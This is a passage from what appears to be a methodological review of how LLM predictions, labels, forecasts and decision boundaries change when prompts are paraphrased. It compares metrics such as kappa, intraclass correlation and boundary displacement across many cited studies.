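Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. If the six answers to a question are not all the same, at most 10 of the 15 pairs can match, so pairwise agreement is at most 90% to 95%. The researchers took the most probable token as the answer, a method that Hua and colleagues found can exaggerate the effect of wording.

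Some of the paraphrases probably changed the task. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", but in HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, the task is to choose which of four endings best continues a passage. If the paraphrase already completes the passage, none of the endings may fit.

Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be *less* accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). Lunardi and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the pattern among the smaller models. The six weakest models have almost identical scores on every benchmark, such as 22% on one and 27% on another, as one would expect if they all chose the same option number every time. This suggests a simple explanation, since a model that always chooses the same option number is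 perfectly consistent under any wording but has an accuracy near 25%.

Kostić and colleagues report changes in scores instead of flips. Their synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.72 points, so at least 7.72% of answers changed between right and wrong on average. They tested the significance of this drop with McNemar's test, which uses the number of questions that changed from right to wrong and the number that changed from wrong to right. The difference between these counts gives the change in accuracy. Publishing both counts would be much more informative, because their sum is the number of flips in correctness.

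*Global Automation Atlas* is easier to compare with the judging study because the 84% to 89% agreement between its reworded and original prompts can be converted to Cohen's kappa. The sample contained equal numbers of work tasks from four exposure levels, two of which count as exposed, so half of the original labels were "exposed". Chance agreement is therefore exactly 50%, whatever the new labels are, which gives kappas of 0.69 to 0.77. Between 96% and 98% of tasks stayed within one exposure level of the original, so most changes were small, but some crossed the threshold between "exposed" and "not exposed".

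On opinion questions, raw agreement and kappa can rank models differently. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, gave five models 200 questions, each with five paraphrases, and allowed the answers "Yes", "No" and "Neither". The average share of paraphrases that matched the majority answer was about 90% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With five paraphrases per question, a 90% average could mean that a model answered all five the same way on anywhere from 50% to 83% of questions, depending on whether the dissenting answers were spread across many questions or concentrated in a few.

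For these three models, the kappa between answers to the original questions and answers to the paraphrases was 0.64 to 0.67. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had kappas of only 0.31, although their raw consistency was also high. Alhetelah and Ahmad interpret this as greater sensitivity to wording. But the kappas could also be low because both models gave one answer to almost every prompt, which would explain why they agreed with each other on 92.9% of them.

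The paraphrases could change a person's answer. One question is whether higher education should be free for students, and a paraphrase of it is whether it would be *fair* to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone could think free university is fair but oppose it because it is too expensive. The financial burden of studying also includes rent, not just tuition. Only one author checked the paraphrases.

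Studies of clinical questions differ on which kind of rewording affects models more. Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms lowered scores on a test of adherence to medical guidelines by 1.25 points out of 50, and grammatical changes lowered them by 0.54. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that models tend to tolerate simple synonyms but often fail when the sentence structure changes. In one example, the patient is a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model diagnoses chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original text and from a version with synonyms, but pulmonary oedema from a version with different syntax.

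The two studies define these changes differently. Kostić and colleagues tried to keep the same words when they changed the grammar, while Alkaeed's syntactic changes can also replace phrases with similar ones. Alkaeed's synonyms can also change the meaning, as when "auscultation" (listening to the body's internal sounds) becomes "stethoscope", the instrument used for it.

### Why the results differ

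Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from their choice of measure. The same model on the same cases could show 70% unanimity across six wordings, 89% agreement between two wordings and a kappa of 0.4. Agreement with the majority is also higher than agreement between pairs. If one of five wordings produces a different label, 80% of the wordings match the majority but only 60% of the pairs agree.

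Studies that use stronger rewordings also tend to find more flips, some of them justified. A new list of criteria, for example, is a bigger change than a new introduction. None of these studies compares mild and strong rewordings on the same cases while holding the meaning fixed, so they can't show how much of the difference between tasks comes from the strength of the rewording.

Ambiguity probably also lowers agreement between prompts. A judge can check whether an answer contains a particular date, but "interesting" has no precise threshold, so small changes in emphasis can change a reply's label. The prompts for "interesting" and "understandable" differ less in their criteria than the quality prompts do, yet their kappas are still well below the 0.69 for supporting evidence. The prevalence of "yes" may explain part of that gap, so a fairer test would compare tasks with similar label frequencies.

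The choice of model affects stability at least as much as the task does, but a model that is more stable on one task can be less stable on another. GPT-oss was the most stable judge of whether replies were understandable and the least stable judge of whether they were interesting. In *Global Automation Atlas*, replacing the labelling model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with GPT-5.4 mini reduced agreement to 75.1%, lower than for any of the rewordings, although the mix of tasks was different. These studies provide little evidence about whether newer models are more stable. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, but they measured how well the two models agreed with each other, not how well GPT-5.1 agreed with itself across wordings.

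### Estimating performance over many variants from few runs

Running every case under 100 variants is expensive. In 2024, Polo and colleagues proposed PromptEval, which estimates accuracy under each variant from a small sample of the combinations. It adapts a model from educational testing that predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly from the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here each prompt variant takes the place of a student. The probability of a correct answer to case *i* under variant *v* is

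1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵥ − βᵢ))),

where θᵥ measures how well the variant works and βᵢ measures how difficult the case is.

PromptEval first selects combinations so that each variant and each case appears about equally often. It runs these and fits θ and β to the results, if possible using features such as prompt embeddings. It then fills in the predicted probability of a correct answer for every combination it did not run. A variant's estimated accuracy is the average of its observed and predicted results, and the estimates for all variants give a distribution of accuracy, with statistics such as the median and the worst 5%. Polo and colleagues found that they could accurately estimate this distribution for 100 templates on MMLU by running 2% of all combinations, the equivalent of two full templates.

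Suppose two variants have θ values of 0.5 and −0.5, and three cases have β values of −2, 0 and 2. The predicted probabilities of a correct answer are:

| Variant | Easy case | Medium case | Hard case | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 58% |
| θ = −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 42% |

Under this formula, the better variant is better for every case. It has no term for a variant that helps with one case and hurts with another, so PromptEval cannot in general recover flips in individual cases. In the earlier example with cases A to D, all four variants would have the same θ and all four cases the same β, so every prediction would be 0.5. These predictions give the right accuracy for each variant but don't show which labels change.

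The overall flip rate can still be estimated from the sampled answers. With the compute of two full runs, each case appears under about two variants. If these are random pairs, the share of cases with matching labels directly estimates pairwise agreement, without the fitted formula. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so with agreement near 90% the standard error would be only about 0.25 percentage points. The unanimity rate is much harder to estimate this way, because a case that splits 90 to 10 over 100 variants isn't unanimous but still gives matching labels in 82% of random pairs.

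For the income question, one could also fit the same formula to the label "above" instead of to correct answers. A higher θ would mean that a wording produces "above" more often, and the formula would predict that the label flips between two wordings when a case's β lies between their θ values. This would work well if rewording moves the model's threshold in the same direction for everyone, but it would miss the effect of a wording that raises predictions for young graduates and lowers them for older people without degrees.

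## Measuring whether numerical predictions stay the same

A model can also answer with a number, such as a probability, price, risk score or rating. Exact agreement is the wrong test for these answers, because it treats forecasts of 50% and 51% as just as inconsistent as 5% and 95%. Forecasts often differ by a point or two even between runs of the same prompt. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) therefore uses a score that grows smoothly with the size of the gap. Rounding also distorts exact agreement, since a model that answers in multiples of ten will repeat its exact answer more often than one that answers to the nearest percent.

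Converting numerical predictions to labels before comparing them loses too much information. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 give the same yes-or-no prediction but express very different confidence.

### Four parts of a prediction

Let *y*ᵢᵥᵣ be the prediction for case *i* under wording *v* in run *r*. It is the sum of an overall average and four other parts:

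*y*ᵢᵥᵣ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵥ + *c*ᵢᵥ + *e*ᵢᵥᵣ.

The case effect *a*ᵢ is how far the case's typical prediction lies from the average μ. The wording effect *b*ᵥ raises or lowers every prediction made with that wording by the same amount. The interaction *c*ᵢᵥ is the further change that a wording causes in one case, and *e*ᵢᵥᵣ is the noise between repeated runs. The variances of these four parts are *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* in Messing's formula for the uncertainty of an average.

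Users normally want the case effect. They can remove a wording effect by subtracting the difference in means or by moving the decision threshold. A single correction can't remove an interaction between case and wording, because the wording raises the predictions for some cases and lowers them for others. Averaging several runs of one wording reduces only the repeat noise.

As with labels, separating the effect of wording from noise requires repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) runs each combination three times. The calculation also needs raw scores. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares models instead of wordings, does not standardise the scores because that would erase differences in their average level.

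One faulty variant can dominate the result. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt because it didn't ask for a letter, and many replies to it were cut off as a result. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance in average accuracy from 2.7% to 70%.

Averaging over wordings can also hide strong effects in opposite directions. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) added a sentence about a behavioural rule to the profiles of simulated people, using 26 wordings for each rule. For aversion to inequality, the average effect was near zero, but the effects of individual wordings ranged from −1.18 to +0.76 standard deviations. The standard error of an average over *k* wordings is the standard deviation of their effects divided by √*k*. If that standard deviation were 0.5, reducing the standard error to 0.1, the study's target,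 would take 25 wordings.

### Three measures of stability

The mean absolute difference between two wordings *v* and *w* is the average of |*y*ᵢᵥ − *y*ᵢ_w| over all cases. It is easy to interpret because it has the same units as the prediction, but it includes repeat noise. The noise is easier to remove from squared differences. The expected squared difference is 2(*B* + *C* + *D*) between single runs of two randomly chosen wordings, and 2*D* between two runs of the same wording. Half the difference between these values is *B* + *C*, the variance due to wording.

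Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the cases under two wordings. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The wording effect doesn't change it, because adding the same number to every prediction leaves their order the same.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between cases. It has two versions:

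agreement = *A*/(*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*)

consistency = *A*/(*A* + *C* + *D*).

Absolute reliability counts a uniform shift in predictions as an error, but relative reliability does not. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes the same distinction. Both measures depend on how varied the cases are. If the case effects have a standard deviation of 20 points and everything else combined has a standard deviation of 5, agreement is 400/425, or 0.94. If the cases are more uniform and their effects have a standard deviation of only 5, agreement falls to 0.50, although the wordings disagree just as much as before.

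### The same average change with different consequences

Suppose a model forecasts six cases under an original wording and two variants, with no repeat noise:

| Case | Original | Variant X | Variant Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| 4 | 46% | 51% | 41% |
| 5 | 49% | 54% | 44% |
| 6 | 64% | 69% | 59% |

Variant X adds five percentage points to every forecast. If a program answers "yes" at 50% or above, its answers for cases 4 and 5 change from "no" to "yes", as would its answer for any other case originally forecast at 45% or more but below 50%. Variant Y raises three forecasts and lowers three, which leaves the mean at 46% but moves cases 2 and 3 ahead of cases 4 and 5.

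| Compared with the original | Variant X | Variant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean | +5 points | 0 |
| Mean absolute difference | 5 points | 5 points |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.54 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 | 0.82 |
| Intraclass correlation, agreement | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Labels that flip at 50% | 2 | 0 |
| Cases replaced in the top three | 0 | 2 |

The mean absolute difference can't distinguish the two variants. Variant X matters to a bank that rejects everyone above a fixed risk, while variant Y matters to a clinic that gives its three places to the patients at highest risk. The change in the mean and the rank correlation are therefore worth reporting alongside the mean absolute difference.

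A uniform shift is impossible near the ends of a scale, since a forecast of 97% can't rise by five points. For probabilities, one can apply the decomposition to the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit. For ratings such as JudgeSense's one-to-five scores, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the formula

P(rating ≥ *k*) = 1/(1 + e^(−αᵥ(θᵢ − βᵥₖ))).

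Here θᵢ is the quality of the response, which is the same for every wording. Each wording has its own thresholds βᵥₖ and its own αᵥ, which measures how sharply that wording separates good responses from bad ones. Lower thresholds produce higher ratings for responses of the same quality.

### Predicted effects of homelessness

*Large Language Model-Generated Behavioral Patterns for Epidemiological Modeling* (Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind, 2026) tested whether the direction of a predicted effect stays the same when the prompt is reworded. The researchers took 224 profiles of people who inject drugs from an existing simulation of Chicago. Three models predicted each person's behaviour twice, once with stable housing and once homeless. For nine numerical outcomes, the researchers noted whether homelessness raised the prediction, lowered it or left it unchanged. They then repeated the procedure with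 one paraphrase of the prompt, which gave 2,016 profile-outcome pairs to compare for each model.

| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek v3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting in public | 100.0% | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| Weekly injections | 97.3% | 99.6% | 33.5% |
| Injection partners | 71.4% | 90.6% | 35.3% |
| Overdoses | 49.1% | 100.0% | 32.1% |
| **Same direction, all nine outcomes** | **82.8%** | **93.3%** | **57.3%** |

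Subtracting one prediction from another made under the same wording cancels any shift the wording adds to both. If the paraphrase added two injections a week to every prediction, the effect of homelessness would stay the same. The changes of direction must therefore come from interactions or repeat noise. Mao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and didn't repeat the prompts, so they can't say how much comes from each.

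If increases, decreases and no change were equally common, a third of the pairs would match by chance. GPT-OSS's predictions matched about that often on the last three outcomes in the table. But a change from a tiny increase to no change counts as a mismatch, just as a complete reversal does, and most of the predicted effects were small. The predicted effect on public injecting was much larger, and its direction was almost always the same under both wordings.

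Two zero effects also count as agreement. DeepSeek appears to have predicted the same number of overdoses for everyone, so its 100% agreement is not evidence of a stable estimate.

Mao and colleagues also asked the models directly about 32 relationships, such as whether homelessness increases overdoses. Claude and DeepSeek each gave the same answer under both wordings for 31 of them, and GPT-OSS did for 28. The models' general knowledge was apparently more stable than their predictions for individuals, although a question with a few broad answers is easier to answer consistently.

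### AlienBench

Real wordings can produce both patterns from the six-case example. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, asked ten models to describe an alien creature. Three judge models then counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry and locomotion, differed from those of typical Earth animals. The models' mean scores were compared across the 15 pairs formed by the original prompt and five handwritten rewordings. The median rank correlation was 0.75, and the median mean absolute difference was 1.21 points on the ten-point scale. Each "case" here is a whole model, so these figures don't measure how stable a single prediction is.

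One rewording asked for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth". It raised the scores of all ten models, by 2.38 points on average, but the rank correlation with the original was 0.88. This is almost a pure wording effect, though it may also reflect a change of meaning, since "organism" includes plants and microbes, which are less likely than a "creature" to have a head or legs.

Another rewording asked the models to "envision" a creature on "an alien world". The average rose by only 0.24 points, but the rank correlation fell to 0.66, which looks like an interaction. However, each model wrote 30 descriptions for the original prompt and only ten for each rewording. If scores vary as much under the rewording as under the original, chance alone would produce a mean absolute difference of about 0.5 points. The observed difference was 0.67, so much of the reordering could be noise.

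### Probability forecasts

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave the same forecasts when 104 questions were paraphrased. One question asks whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of global banana exports by 2035. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases of each question, and the researchers removed invalid ones by hand. They took the median of several runs for each wording and recorded the largest gap between any two wordings of a question. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this gap averaged 21 percentage points and exceeded 20 points on 30.8% of questions. For GPT-4, it averaged 13 points and exceeded 20 points on 12.5% of questions. The researchers also asked the identical question four times and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the gaps above 20 points.

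The largest gap between forecasts tends to grow with the number of wordings. With four normally distributed forecasts, the largest gap is about 1.8 times the average gap between two of them, so GPT-4's 13-point gap would correspond to a typical difference of about 7 points.

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit it offers a gambler. If a model gives 50% to one wording and 60% to another, someone can bet on the event at the lower price and against it at the higher one, and gain whatever happens. For forecasts *p* and *q*, their guaranteed profit is

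−2 log(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))).

The score is about 0.010 for predictions of 50% and 60%, but 0.016 for 1% and 5%, which is reasonable because the second pair differs by a factor of five. A forecaster that always answers 50% would pass the test perfectly. OpenAI's o1-mini exceeded 0.01 on 53% to 56% of paraphrased pairs, which includes any variation between runs. All the models tested are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current forecasters.

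*KairosAgent* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the descriptions given to its time-series forecaster changed the mean absolute error by at most 0.001. This is good evidence that accuracy was stable, but individual forecasts may still have changed.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares 38 prompts that are not paraphrases of one another. For example, some tell the model to start from historical frequencies, and others tell it to reason step by step or use Bayesian reasoning. Differences between their results show the effect of a reasoning strategy, so they don't belong in an estimate of sensitivity to wording.

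### Risk scores and other estimates

There is less evidence on risk scores. Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model trained to predict whether a court case involved a human-rights violation. When they paraphrased one randomly chosen fact, the label flipped only if the original probability was close to 50%. When they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped. Random paraphrases can therefore make a model look safer than it is. But this model was a trained classifier with no prompt template, and the paraphrases reworded the case description.

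Mao and colleagues came closest to testing scores based on a row of data. They also collected hepatitis C risk scores from 0 to 100 for 70 survey participants, but didn't include these scores in their paraphrase test.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared five wordings of a prompt for numerical annotation. Restructuring the clauses shifted the result by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other wordings, while substituting synonyms shifted it by a statistically insignificant 3 points. Kostić and colleagues found the opposite pattern for accuracy on MMLU. The annotation study used only one base prompt, so its result may depend on those particular rewrites.

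### Eliciting a whole distribution

A single number doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. The simplest way to get a distribution is to run the prompt many times at a temperature above zero and record the quantiles of the answers. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs without Autoregression*, drew 100 samples for each series of numbers that Llama 2 7B had to continue. They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict the mean, the median and seven quantiles of these samples from the model's internal activations. The probes found the right order of magnitude over 90% of the time and tracked the spread closely. A trained probe avoids repeated sampling but requires access to the model's activations. The probes were also less well calibrated on unfamiliar data, so in a wording test their errors could look like an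 effect of wording.

A test can also ask the model for its distribution directly. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) divides the possible outcomes into ranges and asks for the probability of each. The stated distribution may differ from the sampled one, and the answer can depend on the format of the question. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlations between confidence stated as a number, as a verbal label and through a choice to answer or pass were only −0.07 to 0.25. They may be low partly because the numerical answers varied little, with 87% of them at 90 or higher. In one test in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), new information moved the probability 7.9 points less when the model gave five weighted estimates than when it gave one directly. A wording test should therefore ask for predictions in the same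 format throughout.

To compare two distributions *P* and *Q*, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With *M* as the average of the two distributions, it is

½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, one if they don't overlap. It doesn't account for how far apart outcomes are, so for prices it is better to compare matching quantiles, such as the two medians and the two 95th percentiles.

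*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) set a limit on this divergence in advance and tested paraphrases in 24 scenarios, with two repeats. The distributions stayed within the limit in 93.8% and 100% of cases. Changing the order of the evidence had a larger effect than paraphrasing. The study also checked that the distributions moved when the evidence changed, which rules out the possibility that they were stable only because the model ignored the evidence.

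Correlation between the two sets of probabilities does not reliably show how far apart they are. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was the only one whose probabilities correlated well across paraphrases (above 0.7), but its distributions diverged more than those of some models with correlations below 0.2.

A model's predictions can have the same mean under two wordings but different spreads. Suppose its sampled estimates of a house price average $1.4 million under both wordings and are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $50,000 under one and $200,000 under the other. A single estimate would exceed a $1.5 million threshold about 2% of the time under the first wording and 31% under the second. The decomposition above would miss this difference because it assumes the same repeat variance *D* for every wording, so *D* is worth calculating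 separately for each.

The spread across cases can change too. In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the average forecast was 45.3% with the control prompt and 47.6% with the prompt for Bayesian reasoning, but the standard deviation across forecasts rose from 18.5 to 25.0 points. The Bayesian prompt produced more forecasts far from 50%, and its forecasts were significantly less accurate.

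## Mapping the boundary and its movement across wordings

Agreement rates show how often labels change, but not which cases they change for. When each case has only a few features, mapping the labels under each wording shows where these cases are.

### Building the map

Liang and colleagues define a model's boundary over all possible prompts, which are too many to map, but a grid of cases is small enough. The evaluator chooses two to four features, gives each a limited set of values, lists every combination, and collects a prediction for each combination under every prompt variant. The evaluator then shades each cell by the share of variants under which the model labels it "above".

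Mayne and colleagues built three such grids. The income grid has 1,920 cases. The house-price grid has 1,600, combining 20 areas, five numbers of bedrooms, four of bathrooms and four of floors. The heart-disease grid has 1,936, combining 11 ages, two sexes, eight blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels. Each extra feature multiplies the number of predictions needed. For example, adding ten possible locations to the house-price grid would raise it to 16,000 cases, or 800,000 predictions across 50 variants.

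A complete grid also contains cases that nobody would submit, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate or a 500-square-foot house with five bedrooms and four bathrooms. These cases do not interfere with locating the boundary, but they are included in any percentage calculated over the grid.

### Contested cases and displacement

Suppose a model judges whether houses cost more than $1,500,000, and the houses differ only in area, from 500 to 10,000 square feet in 20 steps of 500. Under each of five variants, the model labels small houses "below" and large ones "above". The smallest area with the label "above" is 4,000 under one variant, 4,500 under two, 5,000 under another and 5,500 under the last. (These numbers are invented.)

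| Area (sq ft) | 500 to 3,500 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 5,500 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants giving "above" | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The contested region, where the variants disagree, contains three of the 20 areas, or 15%. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) applies the same measure to multiple-choice questions and calls it "ambiguity", a term from research on equally accurate classifiers that disagree about individual cases.

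Displacement, the distance the boundary moves between two variants, ranges from zero to 1,500 square feet in this example and averages 700 over the ten pairs of variants. Since 700 square feet is 1.4 grid steps, two variants disagree on an average of 1.4 of the 20 areas, or 7%. A single unusual variant can enlarge the contested region. Without the variant that starts at 5,500, the region would shrink from three areas to two. The grid's step size also matters, because a boundary that moves from 4,050 to 4,450 square feet flips no label on this grid.

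The flip rate a user would see depends on how many of their real cases fall in the contested region, so none of these figures measures it directly. If houses are spread evenly over the three areas, two variants chosen at random disagree about a house in this region 47% of the time. Switching variants would then flip about 1.4% of labels for a mortgage lender with 3% of its houses in the region, and 28% for an estate agent with 60% of its houses there. The map is the same for both, so it should be combined with a count of each user's real cases in each cell.

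With two features, we can measure displacement row by row, for example as the change in the age at which the model's prediction for bachelor's graduates crosses the income threshold. Measuring displacement across the whole map with a single number requires a common scale for age and education. Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance, which divides the difference in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results. On the income grid, one level of education then counts as much as 3.4 years of age. This scale is a convention, and it treats the step from kindergarten to first grade as equal to the step from a bachelor's to a master's degree.

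### Fragmentation

A boundary can also split into several instead of moving. Suppose that under a sixth variant the model labels a house of 4,000 square feet "above", one of 4,500 "below", and every house of 5,000 or more "above". The label changes three times along the row, so it makes little sense to ask how far the boundary has moved.

*Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) defines fragmentation as the number of separate regions on a map, where a region is a connected group of points with the same label. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, add two measures: the share of neighbouring cells with different labels and the number of label changes along a straight line. In the house example, an ordinary variant has two regions and one change among 19 pairs of neighbours (5%), while the sixth variant has four regions and three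 changes (16%). The share of differing neighbours depends on how fine the grid is. A straight vertical boundary separates 2.6% of neighbouring pairs on a 20-by-20 grid but only 1.0% on a 50-by-50 grid, so this share is comparable only between maps of the same size.

Rounding errors alone can fragment a map. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted the numbers that represent it inside the model until the two most probable next tokens were almost tied. They then changed those numbers by at most 0.00000001 in two directions at once and recorded the most probable token at each point. They found between 779 and 866 regions instead of two, and about 16% of neighbouring points differed in their most probable token, compared with about 0.25% for a straight boundary on a grid of that size. Isolated specks along a boundary therefore need no explanation beyond rounding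 error. Ordinary maps need not be this fragmented, because any rewording is a much larger change and most cases are not close to a tie.

The simplest way to check whether islands are noise is to make the map twice with the same prompt. Islands that stay in the same place belong to the model's response to that prompt, while islands that move are noise. Fragmentation and poor reproducibility can also occur together for reasons other than noise. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli et al., 2022) compared neural networks of different widths. Near the width at which a network can just fit its training data, the boundaries broke into many small regions that were not reproducible. Very narrow and very wide networks had fewer regions and much more reproducible boundaries.

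### Searching along lines when the grid is too large

Most cells of a large grid lie far from the boundary, so predicting all of them is wasteful. Bisection starts from two cases with different labels, tests the case halfway between them, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. In the house example, the search under the first variant starts with 500 ("below") and 10,000 ("above"). It then tests 5,000 ("above"), 2,500 ("below"), 3,500 ("below") and 4,000 ("above"), which places the boundary between 3,500 and 4,000 after six predictions instead of 20. No variant needs more than seven. The full house grid has 80 such rows, so bisection would take at most 560 predictions per variant instead of 1,600.

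Once the search has found one point on the boundary, it can follow the boundary from there. Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions*, start from two points with different labels that lie within a chosen distance of each other. They then test a point at that same distance from both. Its label must match one of the two, so it replaces that one, and the new pair again straddles the boundary. Repeating this step traces the boundary. They used this method to find which combinations of power from two renewable sources a small electricity grid could absorb. At a precision of 0.1 megawatts they needed 282 tests, compared with roughly 7,000 for a full grid of test points with the same spacing.

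The method works only in two dimensions and assumes that the boundary is continuous. If there are separate regions elsewhere, the walk never reaches them. Bisection has a similar limitation, because it finds one change of label on each line and doesn't show whether there are others. This matters for income, which does not always rise with age. A model may label bachelor's graduates "below" at 22, "above" at 45 and "below" again at 90. Bisection between 17 and 96 could not start, because both ends would have the same label. Testing about every tenth year first solves most of the problem. That takes nine predictions per level of education, and four more locate each change of label, so a row with two changes needs 17 predictions instead of 80.

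Random answers are a more serious problem. Suppose the model randomly labels the 5,000-square-foot house "below" under the first variant, whose boundary is really at 4,000. The search then continues among the larger houses and stops at 5,500. One stray answer has moved the measured boundary by 1,500 square feet, as much as the largest real displacement in the example. Goutham and colleagues suggest choosing a precision coarse enough to absorb such variation. With a language model, running each test several times and using the majority label is also worthwhile, at least for the first few steps, where a mistake can move the measured boundary furthest.

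When there are many features, one can search for the boundary along the line between two real cases. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) does this with pairs of correctly classified patients from opposite classes. For a test of wording, the model's labels for the two patients must differ but need not be correct. The patients should also share any feature that has no midpoint, such as sex. For example, the midpoint between a 40-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 120 and a 60-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 160 is a 50-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 140. Ten halvings locate the change in label to within a thousandth of the line's length, however many numerical features there are. Repeating the search under each wording shows how far the crossing moves along the line.

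Lines can also show whether a region is in one piece. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined straight lines between images of ships that a network had classified correctly. Each image could be joined to at least 220 others by a straight line that stayed inside the "ship" region, and every pair was connected by a direct or indirect path within it. An equivalent test for income would check whether everyone on the line between two people labelled "above" gets the same label.

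### Fifty wordings of the income question

Mayne and colleagues used the full grid to check whether the decision boundary stays the same across prompts, as their main experiment assumed. In that experiment, they had asked models for the smallest change to a case that would flip the prediction, and the suggested changes often failed to flip it. If the boundary moved from one prompt to the next, these failures would be weak evidence of how well a model can describe it. So they had o3 write 50 versions of the income prompt, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled all 1,920 combinations of age and education under each version. They chose a temperature of 1.0 to increase the variation.

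Mayne and colleagues mapped the share of the 50 versions under which Llama predicted an income above $50,000. The predictions were stable except in a narrow region around the boundary. Of the counterfactuals that originally failed, 91.4% still failed under all 50 versions. They conclude that an inconsistent boundary can't explain the failures.

That conclusion seems right. About 85% of Llama's attempts at a minimal change on the income grid had failed, or roughly 1,600 cases, so only about 140 would have succeeded under any of the 50 versions. Some of those may have succeeded by chance, since each was tried 50 times at a temperature of 1.0.

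The 91.4% is a poor measure of the boundary's stability, though. Many of the failed suggestions were probably so far from the boundary that no reasonable rewording could have made them work. If a model suggests changing a 20-year-old's education from third grade to fourth grade, the prediction will be "below" before and after the change, whatever the wording. The boundary may also have moved without affecting the figure. Suppose the model suggests changing a graduate's age from 33 to 34, and both ages are labelled "below". If another wording moves the boundary to 30, both labels become "above", but the suggestion still fails because the labels are the same.

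The width of the contested region would be much more informative, but Mayne and colleagues don't report it. Counting the cells whose share is neither zero nor one would be enough to measure it. The width is also hard to judge from the map. A cell where 49 of 50 versions agree has almost the same shade as one where all 50 do, so the region could be wider than it looks.

Fifteen of the 24 education levels fall short of a high-school diploma, and they make up 1,200 of the grid's 1,920 cases, but most American adults have at least a diploma. If nearly all the contested cells lie among the better educated, the contested region could contain a far larger share of real people than of the grid.

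The map also mixes the effect of wording with randomness in the model's answers. If each version was run once per case, a cell with 30 "above" labels and 20 "below" could mean that Llama answers "above" 60% of the time under every version, or that it always answers "above" under 30 versions and "below" under the other 20.

This makes the stable part of the map more convincing. If the average chance of the other label were 6%, all 50 answers would match less than 5% of the time. A cell with 50 identical labels was therefore stable under both rewording and random sampling. In the contested region, the evidence doesn't show whether rewording or sampling caused the labels to differ. One could find out by repeatedly running the original prompt and several of the other versions on the contested cases. These should be new runs, because the old ones were used to decide which cases counted as contested.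 With 200 contested cases, six versions and ten runs of each, this would take 12,000 predictions, an eighth as many as the original experiment.

It's unclear how far the result generalizes. The test used one model from 2024 and a question with only two features. Mayne and colleagues didn't repeat it on their house or heart-disease grids, which have four features. The rewordings may also have been mild, since the six printed versions all keep the question and the two lines giving the person's age and education.

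### Classes that the model learns from the prompt

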